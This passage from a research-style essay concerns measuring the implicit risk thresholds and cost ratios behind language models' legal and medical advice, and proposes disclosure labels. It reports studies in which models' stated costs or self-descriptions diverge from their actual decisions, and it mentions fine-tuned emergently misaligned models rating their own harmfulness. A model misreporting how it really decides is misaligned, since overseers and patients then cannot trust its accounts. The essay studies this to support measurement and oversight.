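The tester writes many versions of the dispute, changing only the strength of the evidence, for example by adding a witness or removing a signed document. In one conversation, the model estimates the chance of winning. In another, it advises the client to accept the offer or go to trial, with no option to refer the question to a lawyer. The tester then fits the curve as before.

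Suppose the model recommends trial only when the chance of winning is above 70%. Settling a case she would have won costs a client $45,000, and losing at trial leaves her $55,000 worse off than settling. In money alone, a missed win is about 0.8 times as bad as a lost trial. The model's threshold implies that it is only about 0.4 times as bad, so the model gives a lost trial roughly twice the relative weight that the money justifies. Repeating the test with claims of different sizes would show whether the model has a fixed threshold or becomes more risk-averse as the stakes grow.

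To test advice on whether to file a claim, the tester sets the offer to zero. The break-even probability is then 20%, so a model that advises filing only above 50% would discourage many claims that are worth bringing on average.

No preprint appears to measure a language model's threshold for advising settlement or filing, though law reviews may contain such a study. Researchers have measured related properties. For example, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines how easily arguments sway models acting as judges and whether those models favour particular parties.

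The closest results concern criminal verdicts. In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) report separately how often models find innocent defendants guilty and guilty defendants innocent. They begin with the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we treat a wrongful acquittal as the missed problem and a wrongful conviction as the unnecessary action, the maxim weights them at 0.1:1, so the threshold for a conviction is about a 91% probability of guilt.

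In one of Jeong and Lee's comparisons, a model with a structured set of legal questions convicted 53% of innocent defendants and acquitted 4% of guilty ones. When the same model also argued the case as a defence lawyer, wrongful convictions fell to 11% and wrongful acquittals rose to 34%. Jeong and Lee describe the defence lawyer as shifting the decision boundary, and the error rates fit that description. But a tester would need the model's probability of guilt in each case to tell how much of the change came from a higher threshold for conviction and how much from better judgement of the evidence.

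Jeong and Lee's study also includes a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to predict verdicts, using artificial examples of innocence. On real acquittals from South Korean courts, it predicted guilty verdicts for 83% of the defendants. They attribute this to cues in the artificial examples that real cases lack. If so, the model failed to recognise innocence, and raising its threshold for guilt would be a poor way to fix it. The mix of cases in the test set also matters, since a model that acquitted everyone would score perfectly on a set containing only acquittals.

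Legal research tools are easier to measure because some already return probabilities. *Commit or Abstain?* removed the correct court holding from 1,670 of 5,314 questions. Language models that write out their answers still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions, although the best of them was 88% accurate when the correct holding was available. The most cautious of the models designed to return probabilities picked a wrong holding in 30%. A tester can fit the curve directly to such a model's probabilities and its decisions to cite or abstain, without a separate question about likelihood.

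## Whether the learned trade-off can be known and disclosed

Asking a model which cost ratio it uses would take one question, while measuring its implicit threshold takes many cases and at least two conversations about each. The evidence so far suggests that models can often report which way they lean but not how far. A developer who wants to disclose a model's revealed trade-off, the cost ratio inferred from its choices, therefore still has to measure it.

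### Self-reported cost ratios

In a revealed-preference study, Yamin and colleagues compared the costs that models state with the decisions they make. They tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, none of which was fine-tuned for medicine. The four tasks were to decide whether a patient had structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, a fever, or colic (in a crying infant).

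For each patient, the model answered whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. The researchers counted a "no" to the first question as deferral. In separate conversations, the model gave the numerical penalty that a false positive, a false negative and a deferral should each carry, once for the task in general and once for a particular patient. Using these penalties and the probabilities elicited from the model, the researchers counted how often it had chosen the action with the lowest expected penalty. They repeated the analysis with penalties inferred from the model's own decisions.

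| Model | Decisions matched by costs stated for the task | By costs stated for the patient | By costs recovered from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

The recovered costs had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they used for scoring. The advantage is probably small, since there were only two ratios to fit. Llama's stated costs did almost as well as its recovered ones, and better on infant crying (66% against 60%), but only because no set of costs explained its decisions well.

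All the models tended to overstate how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. Suppose a triage model reports a ratio of 20:1, but its referrals imply 4:1. A hospital that relied on the reported figure would expect the model to refer everyone whose risk of illness is above about 5%, including the man with the tight chest. The model would instead keep him at home, along with everyone else whose risk is below 20%.

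The largest mismatch was on diabetes, where the costs GPT-5 stated at minimal reasoning matched none of its decisions, while the recovered costs matched 98.6%. Deferral probably explains the mismatch. Yamin and colleagues report that models deferred almost every time in some settings, which pushed the recovered cost of deferral close to zero. Suppose a model states that a false positive costs 1, a missed case 10 and a deferral 2. Diagnosing every patient with diabetes would cost at most 1 per patient, so deferring is never the cheapest choice. A model that states these costs but defers on every patient scores 0%. We can conclude from that score that the model misdescribed its attitude to deferral, but we learn little about how it weighs a missed case against a false positive.

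The wording of the prompts may explain some of the mismatch. The self-report prompt asks what the costs "should be" in a decision support system that the model is helping to design, so a model could sensibly describe an ideal system rather than itself. The self-report prompt also defines deferral as leaving the matter to further testing, while the decision prompt asks only whether the model can decide.

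*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. Across nine evaluations, the predictions had almost no correlation with the measured rates (0.04). Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but it reached 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead. The models seem to have described a typical AI assistant rather than themselves. Where a high rate was harmful, they also predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. None of the nine evaluations measured a cost ratio, but a triage model asked about its caution might similarly describe a typical medical chatbot.

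### Models that describe their own training

Other experiments are more encouraging. Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Tell me about yourself* that they had fine-tuned models to make either risk-seeking or risk-averse choices, using training examples that showed the choices without describing the tendency. According to Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, the models could then report their new tendency with significant accuracy, even though nothing in the prompt revealed it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes one exchange in which a model answered "Risk-seeking" when asked about its predisposition in deciding between two lotteries.

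In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) replicated the result on Gemma-2-9B. They trained the model to choose gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, over smaller guaranteed rewards. Then they asked it whether it preferred risk or safety, how its fine-tuning had taught it to choose between lotteries, and how it would rate itself on a scale from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). They classified all the responses as self-aware.

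A steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations, produced the same result without changing the weights. In a second model, steering vectors from training on insecure code produced self-aware answers about risk only about 11% of the time. The effect therefore depends on what the model learns in training.

A model's self-description can also change with later training, at least for another trait, harmfulness. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models to become harmful and then retrained them to reverse the change. The harmful versions rated themselves as more harmful than the original and retrained versions did.

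Researchers disagree about how models come to describe themselves as risk-seeking. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* interprets Betley's result as requiring the model to have some access to its own internal workings. Plunkett and colleagues allow for the simpler explanation that training a model to take risks also trains it to call itself risk-seeking. This matters for disclosure because a self-description learned as a by-product could stay the same when the behaviour changes.

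Steering experiments show that a model's description of its own risk-taking can differ from its behavior. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied steering vectors to four small open models, then gave them two gambling tasks and two personality questionnaires. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking or of risk-takers' personalities shifted the questionnaire answers clearly more than random vectors did in 31 of 40 tests, but shifted the gambling in none of 40. Vectors built from the models' own choices shifted the gambling in all 16 tests and had only weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. Combining vectors of both kinds made a model describe itself as cautious while it gambled more, or the reverse, in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

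Steering differs from fine-tuning, and training on a written description can change a model's choices, as it did for the two Gemma models that Dhoot and colleagues trained. Still, a developer who trains a medical model on descriptions of a careful doctor should check its triage decisions, because asking the model whether it is careful may only show that it learned the description.

### Direction and size

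Self-report can succeed in some cases and fail in others because naming a direction is much easier than giving a quantity. A model that calls itself risk-averse has picked one of two answers, and it is right whether it is slightly or extremely risk-averse. If fine-tuning lowers a triage model's threshold from 25% to 10%, the model could truthfully report that it now refers patients more readily. But the same report would be true at 20% or 2%, so the man whose risk is 15% could not tell from it whether the model will send him to hospital.

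The models also had different training. The models in the Betley and Bozoukov studies had just been trained on many examples of one tendency, and the lottery questions closely resembled those examples. The models in the four diagnosis tasks had no special training in weighing missed illness against false alarms. A model fine-tuned to a 10:1 triage posture would be trained like the first group, but a hospital would want a number from it, as Yamin and colleagues wanted from theirs. None of these studies tested such a model.

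Plunkett and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could report quantities they had learned through fine-tuning. They invented 100 agents, each with its own kind of decision and five random weights for the features of its options. One agent, Macbeth, chose between flats according to their size, ceiling height and other features. The models trained on 50 choices by each agent and never saw the weights. In new conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each feature when choosing for a given agent.

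| Correlation with the weights inferred from choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' scores show that the answers could not have come from common sense. The further training used half of the agents and the test used the other half, so the models had not simply memorised the weights. The further training also improved the models' reports about new kinds of decision for which they had no fine-tuned weights.

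With correlations at this level, a model's reports can be used to detect a preference but not to set a threshold. A correlation of 0.5 means the reports account for a quarter of the variation in the weights, and 0.75 means a little over half. Even perfectly correlated reports can get the ratio between two weights wrong. If a model reported a weight of 10 as 55 and a weight of 50 as 75, with every other report on the same straight line, the correlation would be 1, but the reports would show a 5:1 ratio as less than 1.4:1. The choices also involved no uncertain outcomes, so they did not test whether a model can report how heavily it weighs one error against another.

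A developer could try to train a medical model to report its own cost ratio. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour, the models got better at some narrow predictions, but their behaviour also changed, so the predictions partly described how they had behaved before fine-tuning. A developer would have to measure the threshold again after such training. Since the developer could then publish that measurement, the model's own report would add little.

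### Labels for clinical AI

Developers know their training data and their intentions, but neither reliably shows what risk posture a model learned. Nghiem and colleagues meant to give slightly more weight to safety, but their formula counted one wrongful refusal about four times as heavily as one harmful answer. Outsiders know even less; for example, they cannot read the instructions that OpenAI gave ChatGPT Health.

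Hospitals already have a form for disclosing some error rates. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* describes a one-page label that the institute first published in 2020 for a sepsis-warning model. The institute has since adapted the label to a US rule on the transparency of algorithms in health software. Its template, *Model Facts* (2025), has fields for two operating points, one for the share of alarms that are correct when the model catches 60% of cases and one for the share of cases caught when 20% of alarms are correct.

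At the second operating point, there are four false alarms for every real case, so acting on all the alarms is better than ignoring them all if a missed case is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. This format suits a model that outputs a score, because the hospital can choose where to set the alarm. A language model that gives advice in words already has a threshold built in, so its label also needs to state that threshold.

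A newer proposal would disclose values directly. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (2026), an *NEJM AI* paper led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, calls for "Values In the Model" labels. According to the University of Minnesota Consortium's announcement, *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, some tools may favour saving costs while others favour patient autonomy or aggressive treatment. In one of the paper's examples, a 60-year-old man has lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns money from each scan recommends an MRI, while a system tuned by an insurer recommends waiting. A doctor could defend either recommendation, and the patient would not know what had shaped it.

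Under the proposal, developers would state whether they had deliberately aligned a system with a particular viewpoint. Testers would also report the system's results on a library of cases in which values conflict, and compare its choices with those of groups such as clinicians, patients and insurers. They would have to renew the library regularly, because the cases would probably end up in the training data of later models.

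*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) reports pilot data for such labels from four general-purpose models. Each model recommended care for one cancer patient and one heart patient, first with no stated preferences and then with 12 different ones, such as a wish to avoid risk. It also rated how aggressive each recommendation was, from 1 to 5. With no stated preferences, GPT-5.2 rated its advice 4 for the heart patient and 3 for the cancer patient, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated its advice 2 for both. Basu concludes that labels would have to be specific to a medical field. But the study used only one patient from each field, so GPT-5.2's two ratings may differ because of the patients and not the fields.

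Basu's ratings also come from the models themselves, and nobody has checked them against clinicians' judgement. A label based on them would have the same weakness as a self-reported cost ratio. Even with independent ratings, "aggressive" or "conservative" only gives a direction. A hospital choosing a triage model needs entries more like these, which are invented:

| Label entry | Example |
|---|---|
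| Decision tested | Emergency department or home, adults with chest pain |
| Implicit threshold | 10% (95% interval 8% to 13%) |
| Cost ratio | 9:1 (about 12:1 to 7:1) |
| Decisions that the threshold reproduces | 88%, against 55% for a rule that sends everyone |
| Patients deferred to a doctor | 6% |
| Calibration near the threshold | 14% of patients given a 10% risk had an emergency |
| Version tested | Model release, instructions and reasoning setting |

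The hospital should read the other entries in light of the calibration entry. This model acts when it estimates a 10% risk, but the true risk at that point is 14%, so it treats patients as a calibrated model with a ratio of about 6:1 would. A hospital that wanted 9:1 would need to correct the probabilities or lower the threshold.

A legal label could follow the same format. For a decision about whether to settle or go to trial over a $100,000 claim, it might show the model's threshold beside the break-even probability for the stated offer and costs. Larger claims would need their own entries.

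### What a user can find out

Without a label, a user can work out only rough limits on the trade-off. Suppose a model advises the man with the tight chest to go to hospital and, in a separate conversation, estimates his risk at 15%. Its threshold is then probably below 15%, which implies a cost ratio above 5.7:1, but the ratio could be 6:1 or 100:1. If a doctor removes a symptom from the description and the model now estimates 8% and advises him to stay at home, the ratio is probably between 5.7:1 and 11.5:1. These limits are unreliable if the model's decisions near the threshold are inconsistent, and most patients would not think to run the test.

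Asking a model whether it considered the patient's wishes is less informative than testing how its advice changes with them. In Basu's pilot, all four models acknowledged the stated preference every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on the five-point scale. Some preferences should not change the advice much, so a small shift can be reasonable. The direction of the shift is a better test. DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the direction Basu expected, while Gemini 3 Pro's did so 62.5% of the time. A patient could not distinguish the two models by their acknowledgments, because both always gave one.

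### The comparison with doctors

Doctors usually can't state their thresholds either, so it may seem unfair to expect a model to state its own. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best correlation observed between how people say they weigh the features of a choice and how they actually weigh them is about 0.80, and that some studies found people much less accurate. Their trained models reached about 0.75, close to the best human result.

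One reply is that a patient can question a doctor about a single case. The town doctor may be unable to give a cost ratio, but she can explain that she is sending the man to hospital because nobody could watch him overnight. If he answers that his daughter is a nurse and will stay with him, the doctor may change her advice, even though neither of them has mentioned a number.

Language models can also answer questions about a single case, but in the four diagnosis tasks this did not reliably make their reports more accurate. When Yamin and colleagues asked about a particular patient instead of the task as a whole, the stated costs matched more decisions for two of the four configurations, about the same number for one, and fewer for DeepSeek-R1. A doctor's explanation may also be a rationalisation. The man can test either the doctor's explanation or the model's by changing the facts and seeing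 whether the advice changes.

A model's threshold is easier to measure than a doctor's. Before release, a developer can test the model on a thousand similar cases, with no memory of one carrying over to the next, and publish the threshold, whereas no doctor could be tested this way. Doctors can't state their own thresholds, which is a good reason not to rely on a model's self-report, but it doesn't excuse the developer from measuring the model's threshold.

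## Whether training moves the threshold or the probability estimates

Suppose a developer trains a triage model on the town doctor's labels, and it sends every patient whose true chance of an emergency is above 1/11. It may have learned the doctor's 10:1 cost ratio, or it may have learned to overestimate the chance of an emergency. A model that multiplies the true odds by ten and then sends everyone whose estimated chance is above 50% would send exactly the same patients, so a tester who sees only the decisions can't tell which of the two the model learned.

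### The same advice from different estimates

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For the man with the tight chest they are 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. Multiplying by ten gives 1.8, which is a probability of 64%. More generally, a model that multiplies the true odds by $k$ and applies a cost ratio of $r$:1 sends a patient when

$$k \times \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{1}{r}$$

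The decisions therefore depend only on the product $k \times r$. In each row of this table the product is ten:

| Odds multiplied by | Cost ratio | Acts when its own estimate exceeds | Estimate for the man at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:1 | 9% | 15% |
| 2 | 5:1 | 17% | 26% |
| 5 | 2:1 | 33% | 47% |
| 10 | 1:1 | 50% | 64% |

All four models send the same patients and rank them in the same order. AUROC depends only on that order, so a high value, such as the 0.95 to 0.99 in the triage study by Yamin and colleagues, is no evidence against inflated odds.

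The difference matters to anyone who uses the model's probability estimate, but not to a patient who only follows its advice. Suppose a clinician in the town asks the model in the last row how likely an emergency is, then applies her own 10:1 ratio to the answer. She sends everyone with a reported risk above 9% for emergency care. A reported 9% corresponds to true odds of 0.01, or a risk of about 1%, so she acts as if her ratio were 100:1 because both the model's estimate and her threshold include caution.

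If a hundred patients each have a 2% risk and the model reports 17%, she sends them all, and 98 make the trip unnecessarily. By her own ratio, that is a loss of 98 units, while keeping them all would have meant a loss of 20. The island clinic, applying its 3:1 ratio to the same model's numbers, would act as if its ratio were 30:1 and fly out the man it meant to keep.

In a legal model the distortion may run the other way, with a model that has learned to advise against doubtful claims understating the chance of winning. In the case of the $100,000 claim with a $35,000 offer and $20,000 in trial costs, trial is better if the chance of winning is above 55%. If the true chance is 60% and the model halves the odds, it reports 43%, and a lawyer who does the settlement arithmetic correctly will tell her client to settle. If the other side's insurer used the same number to decide how much money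 to set aside for the claim, it would set aside too little.

### Why training on actions could change either one

A toy model shows why the labels don't settle the matter. Its score for "go" is a sum:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + a + b$$

Here $p$ is the true risk, $a$ is any exaggeration in the model's estimate, and $b$ is the logarithm of its cost ratio. The model favours "go" when the score is positive. Both $a$ and $b$ start at zero, so the model initially doesn't exaggerate risk and has a 1:1 cost ratio. Training on the town doctor's labels raises $a + b$ to $\log 10$.

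The training loss depends only on that sum. A small increase in $a$ lowers the loss exactly as much as the same increase in $b$, so training in small, equal steps moves them together, and each ends at half of $\log 10$. The resulting model multiplies the odds by 3.2, which puts the man's risk at 36%, and it acts when a risk reaches 24%. Its threshold reflects only part of the doctor's ratio, and its inflated risk estimates make up the rest.

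A language model doesn't store its estimates and priorities as two separate numbers, and which of them training changes more may depend on the content of the example answers. If the examples contain only "go" or "stay", they don't train the model to answer "how likely is it?", and its answers to that question might hardly change. Examples that include explanations could change those answers more. "This sounds like a heart attack" and "this is probably indigestion, but a hospital should rule out a heart attack" both send the man to hospital, but only the second fits a 15% risk.

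It is also unclear which measurement best reflects the model's probability estimate. A tester can ask the model to state a probability, ask whether the case is an emergency and read the probability it gives to the token "yes", or, with access to the activations, try to predict the outcome from them. The three results can disagree because a stated probability is text the model has learned to produce, and training may change how it writes numbers without changing the other two measurements.

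The probability of the "go" token is yet another quantity. A model trained on the town doctor's labels might give "go" a probability of 99% for the man without being wrong, because the 99% is how likely the model is to advise going, not how likely the emergency is. DPO can produce a probability this high even when the labels are divided. Someone who read it as a risk estimate would conclude that training had inflated the model's estimate of the risk, when it may not have.

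### Evidence from trained gamblers

Wang and colleagues found a hint that training a model on choices can also change how risky it rates activities. They gave some of their DPO-trained models the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, a questionnaire that separately scores willingness to take risks and how risky the same activities seem. The model trained towards the most risk-seeking utility function had the highest scores for financial risk-taking and the lowest for perceived risk. Its training gambles all stated their probabilities, so fitting the labels did not require it to misjudge how likely anything was.

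This would be direct evidence of distorted estimates if "how risky" meant "how likely". But a person less bothered by losing than her neighbour may call the same bet less risky while agreeing with him on the odds. The model may also have learned to answer questionnaires as a bold person would. In the steering experiments of Kocielnik and colleagues, models' questionnaire answers changed while their gambling stayed the same. Asking for probabilities would have helped to separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues did not do so.

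### Evidence from prompts

Yamin and colleagues' study of four diagnosis tasks tests a related question without any training. How bad it would be to miss an illness has no bearing on how likely the illness is, so stating the error costs in the prompt should leave a model's probability estimate alone. Yamin and colleagues compared the estimates that four models gave with and without stated costs. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) differences, in percentage points:

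| Model | Same question repeated | With and without stated costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9 | 11 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 | 22 |

The second column includes ordinary variation from one answer to the next. If the two sources of variation combine like independent errors, changing the stated costs shifts the estimates by about 6 points in GPT-5 at high reasoning and about 20 in Llama. These figures give the size of the shift but not its direction, so they don't show whether the estimates rose when the stated cost of a missed illness rose, as they would if caution were affecting them.

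The fitted cost ratios are more informative on that point. Refitting them with the cost-framed estimates changed the ratio of the cost of a missed illness to that of a false alarm by a median of 0.12 to 0.20 for three of the configurations and by 0.59 for Llama. A change of 0.12 would turn 4:1 into 4.12:1. If the stated costs had multiplied the odds several times over, the fitted ratios would have changed much more, so most of the shifts probably went in both directions and cancelled out. That is reassuring about prompts, at least for three of the four configurations, but fine-tuning changes the weights and could have a larger or more one-sided effect.

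Supplying the true probabilities did not improve the models' decisions as predicted. If a model's estimates and costs are separate, giving it better estimates should improve its decisions by a predictable amount. The researchers used each model's recovered costs and the true probabilities to calculate how far the total cost of its errors should fall. They then put the true probabilities in the prompt and measured the actual fall. The correlation between the predicted and actual improvements was −0.26, meaning that larger predicted improvements were weakly associated with smaller actual ones.

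They then re-estimated the costs from the new decisions and repeated the calculation, and the correlation rose to 0.75. Some of that rise is automatic, because the new costs come from the same decisions they help predict. Still, the models behaved as though deferral had a higher cost once they were given a number. Instructions about costs worked more as intended. With the estimates held fixed, the correlation between predicted and actual improvements was 0.56 when the researchers assumed that each model applied the stated costs exactly, and 0.91 when they used the costs it seemed to have applied.

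This makes stating the man's 15% risk in the prompt a weaker check, because the number may also change how the model weighs the errors. A tester can reduce the problem by giving the model the same sentence before and after fine-tuning, since a side effect that is equal in both cases will cancel out. Removing the option to defer may also help.

Models decide more consistently when the prompt supplies a probability. One set of costs then matched 90% to 99% of each model's decisions, compared with 61% to 82% without a supplied probability. A threshold measured this way may be more precise, but it may not be the one the model uses when the prompt gives no probability.

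### Whether the stated probability explains the decision

A model's risk estimate can be calibrated and still omit information that the model uses in its decisions. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 15% risk of an emergency, and 15 of them have one. It sends 50 patients to emergency care, including 12 of those 15, and the other 3 are among the 50 it doesn't send. The 15% estimate is right on average, but 24% of the patients the model sent had emergencies, compared with 6% of the rest.

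In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues turn this into a test with two conditions. First, once the stated probability is known, also knowing the decision should not improve a prediction of the outcome. Second, as the stated probability rises, the model should shift towards actions that make more sense when the illness is present. They prove that a model meets both conditions if and only if its decisions are those of some roughly rational agent who believes the stated probabilities. The proof doesn't assume any particular weighting of errors, so the test works even when nobody knows how the model weighs one kind of error against another.

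The stated probabilities failed the first condition in all 16 combinations of model and task, and recalibrating them did not help. The failure was larger for Llama 4 Scout, where knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15%, than for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, where the reduction was only about 5% or 6%. The second condition was clearly violated only once, by Llama on the fever task. For the stronger models, the stated probability is an imperfect but useful summary of what drives the decision.

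These tests can't detect double-counted caution, however. A model that multiplies every patient's odds by ten would meet both conditions. Its estimates omit no information, because anyone who knows the multiplier can recover the true risk, and its decisions still rise with its estimates. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out a model that misreports its beliefs. They mention fine-tuning as a possible cause of systematically distorted probabilities but don't test it.

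Another check in the same study could detect inflated odds even when nobody knows the outcomes. A risk estimate made before a blood test should equal the average of the estimates for each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose the man's true risk would rise from 15% to 60% after a positive result and fall to 5% after a negative one. The chance of a positive result is then 18%. A model that multiplies the odds by ten gives him 64% before the test, 94% after a positive result and 34% after a negative one. If it correctly puts the chance of a positive result at 18%, the weighted average is 45%, well below 64%. Ordinary models failed this check by a wide margin in Yamin and colleagues' experiments, so a tester would need to look for a gap that grew during fine-tuning.

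### Looking inside the model

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models 60 vignettes reconstructed from the ChatGPT Health study. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activations whether the patient belonged in the emergency department. The probe had an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00 when it used activations from the patient's description. When it used activations from just before a multiple-choice answer, its AUROC fell to 0.87 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.53, close to chance, for Qwen3-8B.

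Changing only the answer format can also change a model's advice. In 14 cases, Gemma 3 4B chose an unacceptable level of care from four lettered options but recommended an acceptable one in free text. The two answers were always one level apart. This suggests that something late in the answering process can change a model's advice without changing its assessment of the patient. A change in the threshold alone would have the same effect.

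The comparison can't show that fine-tuning works this way. The answer instructions came after the patient's description, and these models process text from left to right, so the activations over the description had to be the same in both formats. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can alter those activations. The probe's failures are also hard to interpret. Qwen still chose an acceptable answer in three-quarters of the multiple-choice cases, so some information about urgency reached its answers in a form the probe missed.

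### Calibration after fine-tuning

Studies of calibration are more relevant to this question, though they mostly measure a different distortion. They compare how confident a model is in its answers with how often those answers are right. They often report the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 90% sure of each answer in a group and 70% of them are right, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points.

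*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pretrained models are typically well calibrated and that preference training, including DPO, makes them overconfident. Further fine-tuning for calibration largely reversed this. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) describes similar overconfidence after SFT on specialist data and traces it mainly to examples that matched what the model already knew. Examples with new knowledge improved calibration. If the same holds for triage, training a capable model on chest-pain cases may make it overconfident, because it already knows most of the medicine and only has to learn the doctor's threshold.

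Overconfidence differs from the inflation that would make caution count twice. Inflation raises every patient's risk, whereas overconfidence pushes estimates away from 50% in both directions. The table compares a model that multiplies the odds by ten with an overconfident one that squares them:

| True risk | Odds multiplied by ten | Odds squared |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 29% | 0.2% |
| 15% | 64% | 3% |
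| 35% | 84% | 22% |
| 70% | 96% | 84% |

A clinician who applied her 10:1 ratio to the overconfident numbers would keep the man with the tight chest at home. She would act only when the true risk exceeded 24%, as though her ratio were about 3:1. Fine-tuning on cautious labels could therefore make a model's advice more cautious while leading people who apply their own thresholds to its probability estimates to act less cautiously than before.

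The nearest comparison in medicine is Keng and Sun (2026), *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, which found that UltraMedical, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on medical text, was more overconfident than the original. One task was deciding whether a term in a patient's record was medical jargon. Among the items that only one of the two models got right, UltraMedical labeled an ordinary term as jargon in 367 of its 368 errors, while the general model missed jargon in 196 of its 197.

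The medical version was both more confident and more likely to answer "jargon", but the study can't show whether its estimates rose or its threshold fell, because the researchers read the confidence and the decision from the same pair of scores, one for each answer. They did not ask separately how likely the term was to be jargon. The task also involved no clinical risk, and the training was not meant to bias the model toward either answer.

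Other medical comparisons give mixed results on the effect of specialist training. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, had three language models judge how three pairs of medical and general models answered 200 patients' questions. Overconfident assertions were more severe in two of the medical models than in their general counterparts, by about 0.2 and 0.26 points on a scale from 0 to 5, but not in Med42, which had been trained on clinical instructions. The judges rated wording, not calibration, and agreed poorly on this category. One of the two increases came from a pair built on different base models, so medical training may not have caused it.

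*Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 44% for a medical model and 28% for a general one on questions about medical images, though the two were again built on different underlying models. In *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025), by contrast, the specialist models looked better calibrated than the general ones on medical questions, although one of them, Meditron-7B, was overconfident when its confidence was between 40% and 80%. Medical training does not seem to have a consistent effect on calibration, and none of these comparisons involved labels chosen to favour one kind of error.

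A regular distortion is at least repairable. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), fitting a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy cut the average calibration error on closed questions about medical images from 0.24 to between 0.03 and 0.04, without retraining the models. For a triage model with inflated odds, such a curve would divide the odds by ten, and the clinician could again apply her own ratio. (She could also choose a threshold that offsets the inflation.)

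Recalibration cannot add information that the confidence scores lack. The medical image model with the 44% error had an AUROC of 49%, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. After perfect recalibration, it would give nearly every answer the same confidence.

### An experiment to separate the two

The two copies of a model trained on the town and island doctors' labels would make a good experiment if the developer also recorded their probability estimates. The example answers should differ only in the action they recommend. For simplicity, suppose the original model was calibrated and acted at 50%, and that each copy has learned to send exactly the patients its doctor would send. The possible results are then easy to tell apart:

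| What the labels changed | Estimates for the man at 15% (town, island) | Implicit thresholds (town, island) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the threshold | 15%, 15% | 9%, 25% |
| Only the estimates | 64%, 35% | 50%, 50% |
| Both equally | 36%, 23% | 24%, 37% |

Training will probably move both the threshold and the probability estimates, and the developer can calculate how much each contributes. If the town copy gives the man a probability of 20%, it has multiplied his odds by 1.4. On a logarithmic scale, that accounts for about 15% of the tenfold change in its behaviour, and the change in threshold accounts for the other 85%.

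One patient isn't enough, so the developer should draw calibration curves before and after training and fit a line to each:

$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In this formula, $\hat p$ is the model's estimate and $p$ is the true risk. A calibrated model has $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. Multiplying its estimated odds by ten raises $\alpha$ to 2.3, and squaring them raises $\beta$ to 2. If $\alpha$ is higher in the town copy than in the island copy, the cautious labels have inflated the estimates. If $\beta$ rises equally in both, fine-tuning has made the model overconfident whichever doctor supplied the labels.

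The developer could get the true risks from patient records, sorted into groups of a few hundred similar patients, or from artificial cases with known probabilities. With 200 patients in a group, an observed rate of 15% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from 36%. The developer should also average several estimates for each patient, because repeated answers from the same model can differ by ten points.

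The wording of the probability question affects what it measures. In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues asked how likely it was that a patient needed emergency care. A model that had adopted the town doctor's priorities could fairly answer that a man with a 15% chance of a heart attack does need it, so its answer would rise even if its estimate of his heart attack risk had not changed. Asking for the chance that tests will confirm a heart attack within a day avoids this, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's priorities. Training another pair of copies on answers that include the doctors' reasons would show whether the explanations inflate the estimates.

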